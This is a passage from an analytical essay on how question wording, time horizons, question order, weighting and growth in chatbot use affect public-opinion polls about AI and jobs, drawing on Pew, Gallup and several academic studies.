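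Without an experiment, a change of wording can make a trend impossible to interpret. Zhang and Dafoe took their statement about job creation from eight surveys that the U.S. National Science Foundation ran between 1983 and 2003, whose wording was "computers and factory automation." In 2018, the share who agreed was 12 points lower than in 2003, and the share who didn't know was 18 points higher. But Zhang and Dafoe had changed the technology in the statement to "automation and AI" and moved from telephone to online interviews, and opinion may have changed as well. They had no way to separate these explanations, though they could have measured the effect of the new wording by giving half their sample the old one.

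### Wording effects compared with the trends

In the classic experiments, changing the format, answer choices or question order produced gaps of roughly 6 to 23 points, and the gap was 25 points when Pew added a mention of casualties to its Iraq question. The 7-point rise in the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs is smaller than most of those gaps. If Pew had rewritten the jobs question between 2024 and 2026, the rise would be very weak evidence that opinion had changed.

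Pew kept the question's wording but changed what people read earlier in the survey, including a definition that it dropped. The best evidence on the effects of such texts comes from Hou and colleagues, whose articles about catastrophe didn't change expectations about workers being replaced, and from Battiston and colleagues, whose statement about job losses increased mentions of job losses by 12 points. That statement was much longer than Pew's definition, and participants had to pass a quiz on it. Most people probably read the definition quickly, so it should have had far less effect. Dropping it might have moved the result a few points in either direction, but it is unlikely to account for the whole 7-point change, especially since Quinnipiac and Gallup also found rising pessimism in the same period.

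The 24-point rise in concern among adults under 30 since 2021 is easier to defend. Concern in this group rose 18 points between December 2022 and June 2025, when Pew kept the question and what came just before it the same, so wording can't explain that part. Pew changed what people read only during the 2-point fall before that period and the 8-point rise after it.

Gaps between pollsters are much more likely to come from wording. Offering a middle answer was enough to change the divorce result by 12 points, more than half the 21-point gap between Annenberg and Gallup.

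## How the time horizon affects the answers

Pew's jobs question covers the next 20 years, Gallup's covers 10, and several other pollsters name no period. If people have a rough date in mind for when AI will cause job losses, a longer period should raise the share who expect them, or at least leave it unchanged. Someone who expects mass layoffs in about 2040 would say no to a question about the next 10 years and yes to one about the next 20. Nobody should say yes for 10 years and no for 20, because the longer period contains the shorter one.

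This logic works best for an event that stays true once it has happened, such as losing a particular job. The number of jobs in a country, however, can fall and then recover. Someone might expect millions fewer jobs in 2035 but a full recovery by 2046. Pew asks what AI "will lead to" over the period, so that person could choose "fewer jobs" if they think about the worst year, or "will not make much difference" if they think about the last one.

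The phrase "over the next 20 years" also covers different years each time Pew Research Center asks. In August 2024 the period ended in 2044, and in June 2026 it ended in 2046. A person who had always expected AI to start eliminating jobs in 2045 could have switched to "fewer jobs" between the waves without changing their mind. The start of the period moves too, so any jobs that AI eliminated between the two waves fell within the 2024 forecast but not the 2026 one.

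People may not think in fixed dates, though. Someone who always expects job losses in about ten years will give Pew the same answer every time.

### The 2018 experiment

Zhang and Dafoe tested the effect of the time frame in their 2018 survey. They randomly gave each respondent one of four versions of their statement about job creation. The first read "In general, automation and AI will create more jobs than they will eliminate." The others added "in 10 years," "in 20 years" or "in 50 years" at the end. The original statement had no time frame, which they describe in *Trend across time* as its main ambiguity.

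The table combines "strongly agree" with "agree" and also combines the two kinds of disagreement. The figures are percentages from *Appendix B* of the survey report by the research center GovAI.

| Period in the statement | People | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 484 | 27 | 49 | 24 |
| 10 years | 510 | 21 | 53 | 26 |
| 20 years | 497 | 22 | 52 | 26 |
| 50 years | 509 | 22 | 54 | 24 |

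The answers for 10, 20 and 50 years are almost identical. Zhang and Dafoe also scored each answer from 2 (strongly agree) to −2 (strongly disagree). According to *Appendix C*, the averages were −0.52 when the question gave no period, −0.67 for 10 years, −0.64 for 20 and −0.58 for 50. An F-test comparing the four averages gave F = 1.48 and p = 0.22, meaning that differences at least this large would appear about 22% of the time even if the period made no difference. The share who didn't know hardly varied either.

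With about 500 people in each group, the margin of error for a gap between two groups is about 6 points. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect, such as 15 points between a 10-year question and a 20-year one. It could easily have missed an effect of 4 or 5 points.

The largest gap in the table is between the statement with no time period, which 27% agreed with, and the other three. Naming any period might make people slightly more pessimistic, perhaps because they then picture the change happening. But the gap is close to its margin of error, and it was only about 3 points before weighting.

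The results puzzled Zhang and Dafoe, because people who expect machines to take over more and more tasks should disagree more as the period gets longer. They suggest that people expect an unstable decade, after which institutions adapt and the labor market recovers. In support, they point out that the median respondent saw a 54% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" within 10 years. The survey defined this as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human.

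If people expected a recovery, however, agreement should be clearly higher for 50 years than for 10. Agreement and disagreement were both 1 point higher for 50 years. The average scores did move toward agreement, but the difference between 10 and 50 years could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24).

It seems more likely that most people answered from a general view of AI and jobs and paid little attention to the date. Each person saw only one version, so nothing drew their attention to the period. The same survey has some evidence for this. When Zhang and Dafoe asked everyone in a single question how likely high-level machine intelligence was in 10, 20 and 50 years, the share who put the chance above 60% rose from 39% for 10 years to 58% for 20 and 68% for 50.

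So people respond to dates when a question lists several together. But the two questions also differ in subject. A technology that exists in 2028 will still exist in 2068, so the chances cannot fall with time, whereas the balance between jobs created and jobs eliminated can go either way. Researchers could measure how much of the difference comes from the format by asking a random half of a sample about jobs in 10, 20 and 50 years together, and the other half about only one period.

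### Telling people when AI will arrive

Zhang later ran an experiment with the political scientist Anil Menon that varied the date in a forecast people read before answering questions. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) gives the abstract of their article in *The Journal of Politics*. They surveyed 2,440 U.S. adults in March 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no forecast.

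In each text, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Respondents then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also said how worried they were about losing their job and whether they supported policies such as job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

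Shorter timelines generally raised neither concern about job loss nor support for any of the policies. The 2026 forecast did not alarm people the most, even though it was less than three years away. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, those people were somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the group that had read nothing, but their views on policy were no different.

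*People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (UC Merced, 2025) found that, of the three forecasts, only the one for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more believable than a warning of disruption within two years, but this is a guess because they didn't test how credible each forecast seemed. The result also doesn't prove that the 2060 forecast worked better than the other two, because a slightly weaker effect could have fallen just short of significance.

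ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast raised worry about losing a job within the next decade more than the 2026 forecast did. This is strange, because a technology expected in 36 years is no reason to fear for one's job in the next ten. Perhaps readers noticed that experts expected AI to replace nurses and programmers, and ignored the year.

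Menon and Zhang's experiment varied the date in a forecast rather than the period in a survey question, so it can't show how answers would change if Pew asked about 10 years instead of 20. It does make it less likely that pessimism has risen since 2024 simply because people heard that AI would arrive sooner. But one short text is a weak substitute for two years of news, and people may now find early dates easier to believe than they did in March 2024.

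### Asking whether, and then when

In a Swedish survey, people chose the time period themselves. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults to answer online or on paper between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. The researchers asked whether AI would lead to "a very large increase in unemployment in the future or not." People who thought it would then chose one of six periods.

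| When people expected a very large increase | Share choosing this period | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In less than 1 year | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| In 1–5 years | 8.4% | 9.0% |
| In 6–10 years | 18.8% | 27.8% |
| In 11–15 years | 7.9% | 35.7% |
| In 16–20 years | 3.1% | 38.8% |
| In more than 20 years | 2.1% | 40.9% |
| Never | 59.1% | |

Based on these answers, 9% of Swedes expected a very large increase in unemployment within 5 years, 28% within 10 and 39% within 20. A headline about the same respondents could therefore report about one in eleven or about two in five, depending on the time horizon. The 2018 experiment did not show this cumulative pattern.

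The difference probably comes from the questions. The Swedish survey made everyone who expected unemployment to increase think about when it would happen. It also treated the increase as a single event, so the researchers could add up the answers across periods, but people couldn't say that unemployment would rise and then fall again. The running totals can't fall, because each one includes the one before. They don't show that separate groups of Swedes, each asked about only 5, 10 or 20 years, would have given 9%, 28% and 39%.

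The periods offered may also have influenced the dates people chose. For five of the six developments in the survey, including medical breakthroughs and a major improvement in living standards, 6–10 years was the most popular answer. AI could plausibly bring all five at about the same time, but people with only a vague idea of the future may have picked a period that sounded neither too soon nor too far away. With options of 5, 10, 25 and 50 years, the same people might have chosen later dates.

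Even specialists' forecasts depend heavily on wording. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the survey asked instead about the automation of every occupation, a similar outcome, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later.

The Swedish figures give a rough estimate of how much the moving end date matters in Pew's jobs question. About 3% of Swedes expected a very large increase in unemployment in 16 to 20 years, or roughly 0.6% for each year. At that rate, extending a 20-year period by two years would add just over 1 point. Pew's figures are higher because "fewer jobs" is a much less extreme outcome, and scaling up for that gives about 2 points of the 7-point rise between 2024 and 2026. Americans' dates may differ from Swedes', but if they are at all similar, most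 of the rise must have another cause.

Answers about a shorter period would be more sensitive to when the question is asked. Nearly 19% of Swedes chose 6–10 years, an average of almost 4% for each year. A question about the next five years, like the one Battiston and colleagues asked in 2024, could gain 7 or 8 points in two years even if nobody's expectations changed, because events that people expected later would now fall within the five years. Pew's 20-year period makes its trend easier to trust, although its answers are hard to check.

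Older Swedes who expected a very large increase tended to expect it slightly sooner than younger Swedes who also expected one. A poll about the next 5 years may therefore rank age groups differently from a poll about the next 20.

### A two-year forecast

*The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 25,100 U.S. workers, conducted in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. Workers estimated the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20%. It was 25% among workers who used generative AI in their job and 18% among the rest.

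A minority of very worried workers pulls the average up. More than half (53%) of workers who didn't use AI at work put their risk of losing their job below 5%, as did 40% of those who used it. The average also leaves out people who had never heard of generative AI, because the survey ended for them before the question about job loss. They probably would have given lower figures.

Hartley and colleagues compare the 20% with the risk of losing a job for any reason. In 2024, workers surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated their chance of losing their job over the next 12 months at 13% on average. The actual one-year rate is 16%, according to a government survey. Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers fear AI about as much as all causes of job loss together.

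But the 20% covers two years and the other figures cover one. If the risk is the same each year, 13% a year comes to about 24% over two years, so workers saw AI as accounting for roughly four-fifths of their total risk, which is still a large share for one cause. The paper's conclusion even puts the 20% slightly above the actual two-year rate of job loss from all causes. With a one-year rate of 16%, that could be true only if more than three-quarters of the people who lost a job in the second year had also lost one in the first.

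Hartley and colleagues tested whether AI was reducing employment by comparing occupations that language models could help with a lot to those they could help with little, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In occupations where predicted AI use was 10 points higher, job postings fell 2.7% relative to others, and the share of workers who became unemployed each month rose by 0.14 points, from a usual rate of about 1.1%. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The data were compatible with a fall in postings of up to about 8% and a rise in the monthly rate of up to 0.37 points.

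Hartley and colleagues say these limits rule out anything close to the displacement that people fear. But the limits are monthly, and they accumulate. An extra 0.14% of workers becoming unemployed every month adds up to about 3% over two years, and an extra 0.37% to about 8.5%. The results also depend on how the researchers measure exposure to AI. With a measure from Anthropic based partly on how people use AI, postings fell 11%, a statistically significant drop. Hartley and colleagues trust this measure less, because companies that are already cutting costs may push their staff to use AI more.

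The paper's abstract says the fears "are not borne out," but the periods the forecasts cover haven't ended. Until March 2026 the survey put the question only to people who used AI at work, so the 20% average for all workers refers to a period that ends in March 2028. The earliest forecasts, which AI users made in 2025, will start to come due in 2027. The paper's data on job postings stop in February 2025 and its data on unemployment in November 2025. Its conclusion is more careful than the abstract and leaves open whether workers are correctly predicting losses that haven't arrived or misreading their own experience.

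### Employment data as a check

Among young workers, 2026 employment data come closest to matching the pessimism in the polls. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from the company ADP up to June 2026. Employment among people aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 11% since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and had grown about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

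These figures don't prove that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the difference in trends began before most people used generative AI. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Other evidence does point toward AI. The gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology companies. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that other researchers have also found weaker hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the U.S. and the U.K.

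The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people and less from layoffs. A graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer hasn't lost a job to AI, so a forecast like the one Hartley and colleagues asked for would leave them out, while a question about job opportunities, such as Harvard's, would include them. Pollsters who use these data to judge whether young adults are too pessimistic should start with answers about opportunities.

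In Holy Cross Magazine's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, a sociologist describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 U.S. workers from July and August 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. A 20% loss over two years would mean a yearly rate more than ten times as high. Because the survey covered workers, it may have missed people who had lost a job and not found another.

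None of this can show whether the 71% of Americans who expect fewer jobs by 2046 are right. If AI eliminates few jobs before 2035 and many afterward, they will have been right. Even in 2046, employment statistics won't show this directly, because the population will have changed and nobody will know how many jobs there would have been without AI.

Researchers can make forecasts easier to check by naming a year. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, expert forecasters and the general public about the U.S. economy in 2030 and 2050. The median person in each group expected labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall slightly, in line with an aging population. If AI advanced rapidly, economists expected a much larger drop, from 62% to 55% by 2050,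 and attributed about half of that drop to AI.

A fixed year also has a drawback when a pollster repeats the question. "By 2030" covers four years in 2026 and two in 2028, so the share expecting a sudden change by then should fall as the date approaches without one. With Pew's wording, the period stays the same length and its dates move with each survey.

### Converting one period into another

Converting polls with different periods to the same scale requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. If the risk of losing a job to AI is p in every period, the chance of losing one at least once in n periods is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Twenty years contain ten two-year periods, so under that assumption Hartley and colleagues' 20% over two years becomes 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, over 20 years.

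Workers who answered 20% didn't say that, and most would probably be surprised by it. The formula assumes that everyone faces the same risk and that it stays at 20% for two decades. Other assumptions fit the same two-year figure equally well:

| Assumption | Average risk over 20 years |
| --- | --- |
| Every worker has a 20% risk in every two-year period | 89% |
| Half of workers have a 40% risk in every period, the rest have none | 50% |
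| Every worker's risk starts at 20% and halves in each new period | 35% |
| All the risk falls in the first two years | 20% |

The second assumption fits Hartley and colleagues' results better than the first, since about half of workers put their risk below 5%. But the survey asked only about a two-year period, so it can't show which of the four assumptions is closest to what workers believe. The risk could also rise as AI improves.

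Pew's figures are harder still to convert because they are shares of people rather than probabilities, so the formula doesn't apply. To turn a 20-year share into a 10-year one, a pollster would need to know when people expect the losses to come. In the Swedish survey, 72% of those who expected a very large increase in unemployment within 20 years expected it within 10. If that held for Pew's question, about 51% of adults would answer "fewer jobs" to a 10-year version. If Americans ignored the period, as they seemed to in 2018, about 71% would.

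Gallup found 79% when it asked about the next 10 years, 8 points above Pew's 20-year figure. The shorter period should have produced the same figure or a lower one, so differences in wording and answer choices between the two polls must have outweighed any effect of the time horizon.

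## How AI use and the meaning of "AI" changed between polls

Americans' experience with AI changed between Pew's surveys, regardless of any changes in question wording. In December 2022, 15% of adults had heard or read nothing about AI, and few had tried a chatbot. By February 2026, about half used one. The table shows the main trends, in percent of U.S. adults, from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). A dash means Pew has no comparable figure.

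| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had heard or read a lot about AI | 26 | 33 | 40 | 47 | 48 |
| Had heard a lot about AI chatbots | – | – | 28 | – | 44 |
| Used ChatGPT | – | 18 | 23 | 34 | 44 |
| Used any AI chatbot | – | – | 33 | – | 49 |

Awareness of AI hardly grew in the last year of the table, while ChatGPT use rose 10 points. By then 96% of adults had heard at least a little about AI, so the main change was in how many had used it themselves.

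The growth in chatbot use is probably real, although Pew changed the question. In 2024 it asked whether people had "ever used" a chatbot, and in 2026 whether they "ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and then stopped would have said yes to the older version and probably no to the newer one, so the change should have lowered the 2026 figure. In 2024 Pew also did not put the question to the 28% who had heard nothing about chatbots and counted them as non-users, which can't have missed many users.

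*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports more AI use than Pew found. In a May 2026 survey by Elon University, 65% of adults had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Pew's 49% covers anyone who uses a chatbot at all, so Elon's figure should be the lower one. Growth in the three months between the surveys can't explain the gap. The samples may differ, or people may have counted different things. In Pew's survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and some of them may think of that as using a language model but not a chatbot. The two pollsters found more similar increases, 13 points in a little over a year for Elon and 16 points in a year and a half for Pew.

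Figures for use at work vary even more:

- In September 2025, 21% of workers told Pew that AI did at least some of their work, up from 16% about a year earlier (Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job*).
- In February 2026, 38% of employed adults told Pew they used chatbots for tasks at work.
- In the same month, 50% of employees told Gallup they used AI in their role at least a few times a year, and 28% used it at least a few times a week (Kemp, in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*).

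All three results can be right, because someone who asks a chatbot to reword an email every few months counts toward Gallup's 50% but probably wouldn't say that AI does some of their work.

### What people think of when they hear "AI"

In February 2026, 29% of adults thought first of chatbots when they thought of AI. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 7% named images and videos, and 6% named generative AI or language models in general, so about four in ten thought first of programs that produce text or pictures on request. Another 8% thought first of robots and science fiction. Only 1% mentioned work or jobs, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned driverless cars.

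There are no earlier answers to compare, so the only evidence of what "AI" used to mean is Pew's definition, with its examples of recognizing speech and pictures. Few people now think of anything like that first. The closest category in the 2026 answers is virtual assistants, at 2%, although 35% of adults own a smart speaker that responds to their voice. But Pew's researchers chose the speech and picture examples, and the public may not have thought of them in 2021 either.

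Until Pew dropped it in 2026, the definition may have kept the meaning of "AI" steadier in the surveys than in daily conversation. Answers to another Pew question, about how often people think they interact with AI, hint at the definition's effect. The share answering several times a day or more was 28% in December 2022, 22% in February 2024, 27% that August and 36% in February 2026. People probably didn't encounter AI less often in early 2024 than in the month after ChatGPT's release. But Pew's trend tables have no February 2024 result for the awareness question, which contained the definition, so people in that survey may not have seen it. People who had just read in the definition that AI can recognize pictures might have counted a phone that unlocks by face recognition. This is a guess, because the tables don't show what else Pew asked that month.

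People also count things other than chatbots as contact with AI. In February 2026, 36% of adults said they interacted with AI several times a day, but 16% used chatbots that often, so at least 20% of adults must have been counting something else.

### Judging AI by daily life or by its effects on society

Two people who both picture a chatbot can still answer differently if one thinks about their own use of it and the other about its effects on everyone. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by Second Raven, describes a survey from October 30, 2025, meant to separate these two ways of thinking. Of the 500 U.S. adults surveyed, half agreed and 20% disagreed with the statement, taken from an Ipsos poll, that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking of when they answered.

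Most respondents had pictured tools like ChatGPT or Gemini, and others had pictured search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools. About 64% had considered only how AI affects individuals, for example whether it saves them time. Of these, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. The other 36% had considered at least some effects on society, most often job displacement. Of them, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

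The 31-point gap in agreement is more than three times its margin of error. Second Raven concludes that people's answers depended entirely on what they had in mind, but its interviews can't show that, because people explained their thinking after they had answered. Someone who already disliked AI would naturally bring up layoffs to justify it. A wording experiment could settle this by asking one random group about AI's effects on their own lives and another about its effects on society, then asking both for their overall opinion of AI.

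If Second Raven is right, the national figure could move even if nobody noticed any new benefits or drawbacks of AI. For example, if the share of people who consider society rose from 36% to 50% and each group kept answering as before, agreement would fall by about 4 points.

### Does using AI make people less afraid for their jobs?

Many people find AI useful and still worry about it. In February 2026, 61% of chatbot users told Pew that chatbots helped their productivity, and 9% said they hurt it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that people who used ChatGPT or image generators casually or creatively tended to write about them on social media in neutral or positive terms, but often mentioned a specific worry, such as job displacement.

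Workers who use AI more are also more afraid of losing their job to it. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* compares workers in four waves of a Gallup panel between 2023 and early 2026. In most waves, those who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as occasional users to say that technology was very likely to eliminate their job within five years. The gap between the two groups was widest in 2024, at 6.7 points. Overall, only about 3% to 4% of workers thought their job was very likely to be eliminated.

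Frequent use may cause the fear, since people who watch a program do their tasks may wonder why their employer needs them. But the kind of job could lead to both use and fear, as with the Danish and Indian workers who used AI. Workers who see colleagues leave may also be reacting to that rather than to the software. Kemp found that 23% of employees at organizations that had adopted AI said their organization was cutting staff, compared with 16% elsewhere.

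Makridis followed the same workers over time, so a lasting trait such as an anxious temperament can't explain the results. But they could still reflect changes that happen together, such as an employer bringing in AI and announcing cuts in the same month. The link between AI use and fear was much weaker among workers who felt respected at work or thought their organization cared about their wellbeing. Makridis takes this as evidence that good managers calm people. But workers who expect to lose their job may also think worse of their employer, which could explain part of the pattern.

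If AI use causes fear, its effect on national figures is small. *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026) estimates that frequent use is associated with an increase in perceived risk of about 3 to 13 points, with 6 points in one of the models that controls for the most other factors. About 28% of employees used AI frequently in February 2026. Even if none had done so in 2023, a 6-point effect would have added less than 2 points to the national share who felt at risk. So it isn't surprising that, in Gallup's surveys, the share of employees who thought they were likely to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within five years stayed at 15% between 2023 and 2025, although use was growing. By February 2026 the share was 18%.

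### Experiments on experience

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) measured the effect of AI use itself in a July 2023 experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK. Participants had to improve an email, judge how persuasive two texts were and answer questions about a complicated passage. The researchers encouraged a random half to use ChatGPT and the other half not to use it. Afterward, all participants estimated their chance of losing their job within five years, either to a machine or to someone with better technological skills.

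On average, using ChatGPT had no effect on either fear, but it made people more favorable toward AI. People who used it were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as good for themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit it. Haslberger and colleagues had preregistered the prediction that using ChatGPT would make people more afraid and more negative about AI.

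Some groups may have reacted in opposite ways, which the average does not show. Among people without a university degree, 14% of those who used ChatGPT thought they were likely to lose their job to someone with better skills, compared with 6% of those who worked without it. Among women, the share was 7% with ChatGPT and 13% without it. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because Haslberger and colleagues compared several groups on several questions.

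Using ChatGPT also raised support for government-funded training, even though people didn't feel at greater risk themselves. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people expected to benefit from AI but thought others would need help. That would fit the gap in Pew's surveys between what people expect for themselves and for the country. But the experiment had no question about the number of jobs in the country, so it can't show whether using AI changes what people expect for the country.

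The experiment also had a few features that could hide an effect on people's fear of losing their own jobs. Everyone already had a ChatGPT account, although 23% said they never used it, so even the people who worked without it had some idea of what it could do. Few people in either group expected to lose their job, so there was little fear to reduce. The ChatGPT of 2023 was also far weaker than today's chatbots, and using it for half an hour is very different from watching AI take over parts of one's work for months.

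Being managed by an algorithm doesn't seem to change people's general views either. In a field experiment that began in February 2023, researchers paid American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to sort short texts. They told some workers that an algorithm had assigned their task and others that a member of staff had. Only some workers got the better-paid task they wanted. Several days later, 1,502 of them answered a survey that appeared to come from a different employer, on whether algorithms should make decisions such as who gets parole.

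Workers managed by the algorithm gave much the same answers as everyone else, even when it had turned them down for the better task. They were less satisfied and put in less effort, so they had noticed it. Reading favorable comments about AI as part of the job did make people slightly more supportive of it. The survey didn't cover job loss, but the similar answers are another sign that people may not draw general conclusions about AI from their own experience with it.

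Longer experience might have a larger effect. *SPIRAL integration of generative AI in an undergraduate creative media course* (2025) reports that some students told interviewers before the course that they feared AI would take jobs, and were less afraid by the end. Three of them had come to trust other people to reject AI or limit the damage, which they wouldn't have learned from the software itself. The course had no comparison group, so class discussions could have reassured them as easily as hands-on use.

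### Why do the young use AI most and expect the most harm?

Adults under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group but are also the most likely to expect a negative impact from AI, which suggests that using AI doesn't necessarily reassure people. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that 66% of them use chatbots, 48% expect AI to have a negative impact on society, and 37% expect a negative impact on themselves.

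The next table compares growth in chatbot use between August 2024 and February 2026 with the change in the share of people more concerned than excited about AI between August 2024 and June 2026. The first two columns are percentages, and the last two are changes in percentage points.

| Age | Used chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Change in use | Change in concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
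| 18–29 | 55 | 66 | +11 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 41 | 61 | +20 | +4 |
| 50–64 | 25 | 42 | +17 | −9 |
| 65 and over | 12 | 23 | +11 | 0 |

Changes in use don't predict changes in concern. Use grew by the same amount among the youngest and the oldest adults, but concern rose 16 points in one group and not at all in the other. People aged 30 to 49 have almost caught up with the youngest adults in using chatbots daily (31% versus 34%) and at work (41% versus 43%), but their concern has barely changed.

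At least a third or so of chatbot users under 30 are more concerned than excited about AI. About 34% of adults under 30 don't use chatbots, and 55% are more concerned than excited. Even if every non-user were concerned, the other 21 points would have to come from users, who make up about 66% of the age group. The true share of concerned users is almost certainly higher.

Income groups show the opposite pattern. In the February survey, 66% of upper-income adults used chatbots and 33% expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 41% and 40% of lower-income adults. Adults under 30 used chatbots at the same rate as upper-income adults, but the share who expected AI to be bad for society was 15 points higher.

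One possible reason is that people in well-paid jobs see a chatbot as help with their work, while people looking for their first job see it as a competitor. That fear would be reasonable, given employers' weaker hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI. It wouldn't explain everything, because some of young people's complaints are about how chatbots affect them as users. About 30% of chatbot users under 30 think the tools hurt their creativity, compared with about 17% of users aged 50 to 64. In Elon University's survey, 51% of language model users of all ages had at least sometimes felt lazy when using them, and 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on them.

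Young adults have also heard more about AI (61% have heard a lot), but that doesn't seem to be the reason either. Among all adults, 39% of those who had heard a lot and 41% of those who had heard a little expected AI to have a negative impact on society. Those who had heard a lot were more likely to expect a positive impact (20% vs. 13%).

### How growth in use can change a national figure

If chatbot users and non-users feel differently about AI, the national level of concern can change just because there are more users. Pollsters call this a composition effect. In the example below, the shares of adults who use chatbots come from Pew, but the levels of concern in each group are invented.

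| | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adults who use chatbots (Pew) | 33% | 49% |
| Users who are concerned (invented) | 40% | 40% |
| Non-users who are concerned (invented) | 56% | 56% |
| All adults who are concerned | 50.7% | 48.2% |

Overall concern falls by about 2.6 points, although concern within each group stays the same. The change equals the growth in the share of users multiplied by the gap in concern between users and non-users, or 0.16 × (40 − 56) = −2.56.

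In Pew's surveys, concern was nearly the same in August 2024 (51%) and June 2026 (52%). If the invented figures for 2024 were right, however, concern among users and non-users would have had to rise by at least 2.6 points on average to keep the total flat, for example to about 43% of users and 59% of non-users. Opinion would then have worsened in both groups while the national figure stayed steady.

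The effect of growing AI use on total concern depends on the gap in concern between users and non-users. A 5-point gap would change the total by less than 1 point, and a 30-point gap by nearly 5. If users were more concerned than non-users, as workers who use AI are about their own jobs, growth in use would raise total concern, and a flat total would mean that concern within the groups had fallen. Pew Research Center published the 2026 concern results by age but not by chatbot use, so the direction of the effect is also unknown.

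The example also assumes that people who take up chatbots start to answer like existing users. If they kept their old opinions, the national figure wouldn't change. Suppose the 16% of adults who became users were as concerned as other non-users, at 56%, and stayed that way. Concern among users would rise from 40% to 45% because the newcomers were more worried, but the national figure would still be 50.7%. A poll of users alone would show growing concern even though nobody had changed their mind.

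New users may change their minds on some questions but not others. In the British experiment, ChatGPT made people more favorable to AI in general but no less afraid for their jobs. If Americans react the same way, growth in use would have kept the concern figure slightly lower than it would otherwise have been, with little effect on people's fears for their own jobs.

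## How to compare poll results across years

Two polls taken years apart can give different results because opinion changed, or because the question, the sample or the subject did. Five checks, done in this order, settle most cases:

1. Compare the exact wording of the two questions, the period they cover and the answers they offer.
2. Look at what people read or answered just before, including any preamble.
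3. Compare how the pollster reached people, chose them and weighted their answers.
4. Test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.
5. Ask whether groups changed size, or whether people now understand "AI" differently.

The significance test comes fourth because it is only useful if the comparison has passed the earlier checks. A 10-point gap between the answers to two different questions may be far outside the margin of error and still not be evidence that opinion changed. The last check needs the most data and often has no clear answer, so it is rarely worth doing for a difference that chance could explain.

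### Reading the questionnaires

A chart rarely has enough detail for the first two checks. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) puts all six years of the concern question in one chart, although Pew worded it differently in 2021. Question order is easiest to find in the full questionnaire.

The jobs question passes the first check, because Pew used the same sentence, four answers and 20-year period in August 2024 and June 2026. The order of the questions changed, which is more of a problem. According to Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2025), people in the 2024 wave read the definition of AI, answered six general questions about it, and rated its likely impact on five areas of life before they reached the jobs question. The five areas included the economy for a random half of people and how people do their jobs for the other half. In June 2026,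 people answered only two questions first, the concern question and one that Pew hasn't published.

Thinking about AI in hospitals and schools just before answering a question about jobs may make people more hopeful or more pessimistic about jobs. Pew could check part of this because it randomly assigned which areas each person rated. If the half who had just rated "how people do their jobs" answered the jobs question noticeably differently from the other half, the order of questions would matter. That comparison would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

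### The sample and the weights

For the jobs question, Pew used the same panel, the same survey firm and almost the same mix of online and telephone interviews both times, but it changed the weighting. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2024) has no weighting target for past votes or for party within each age group. Pew had added both by June 2025.

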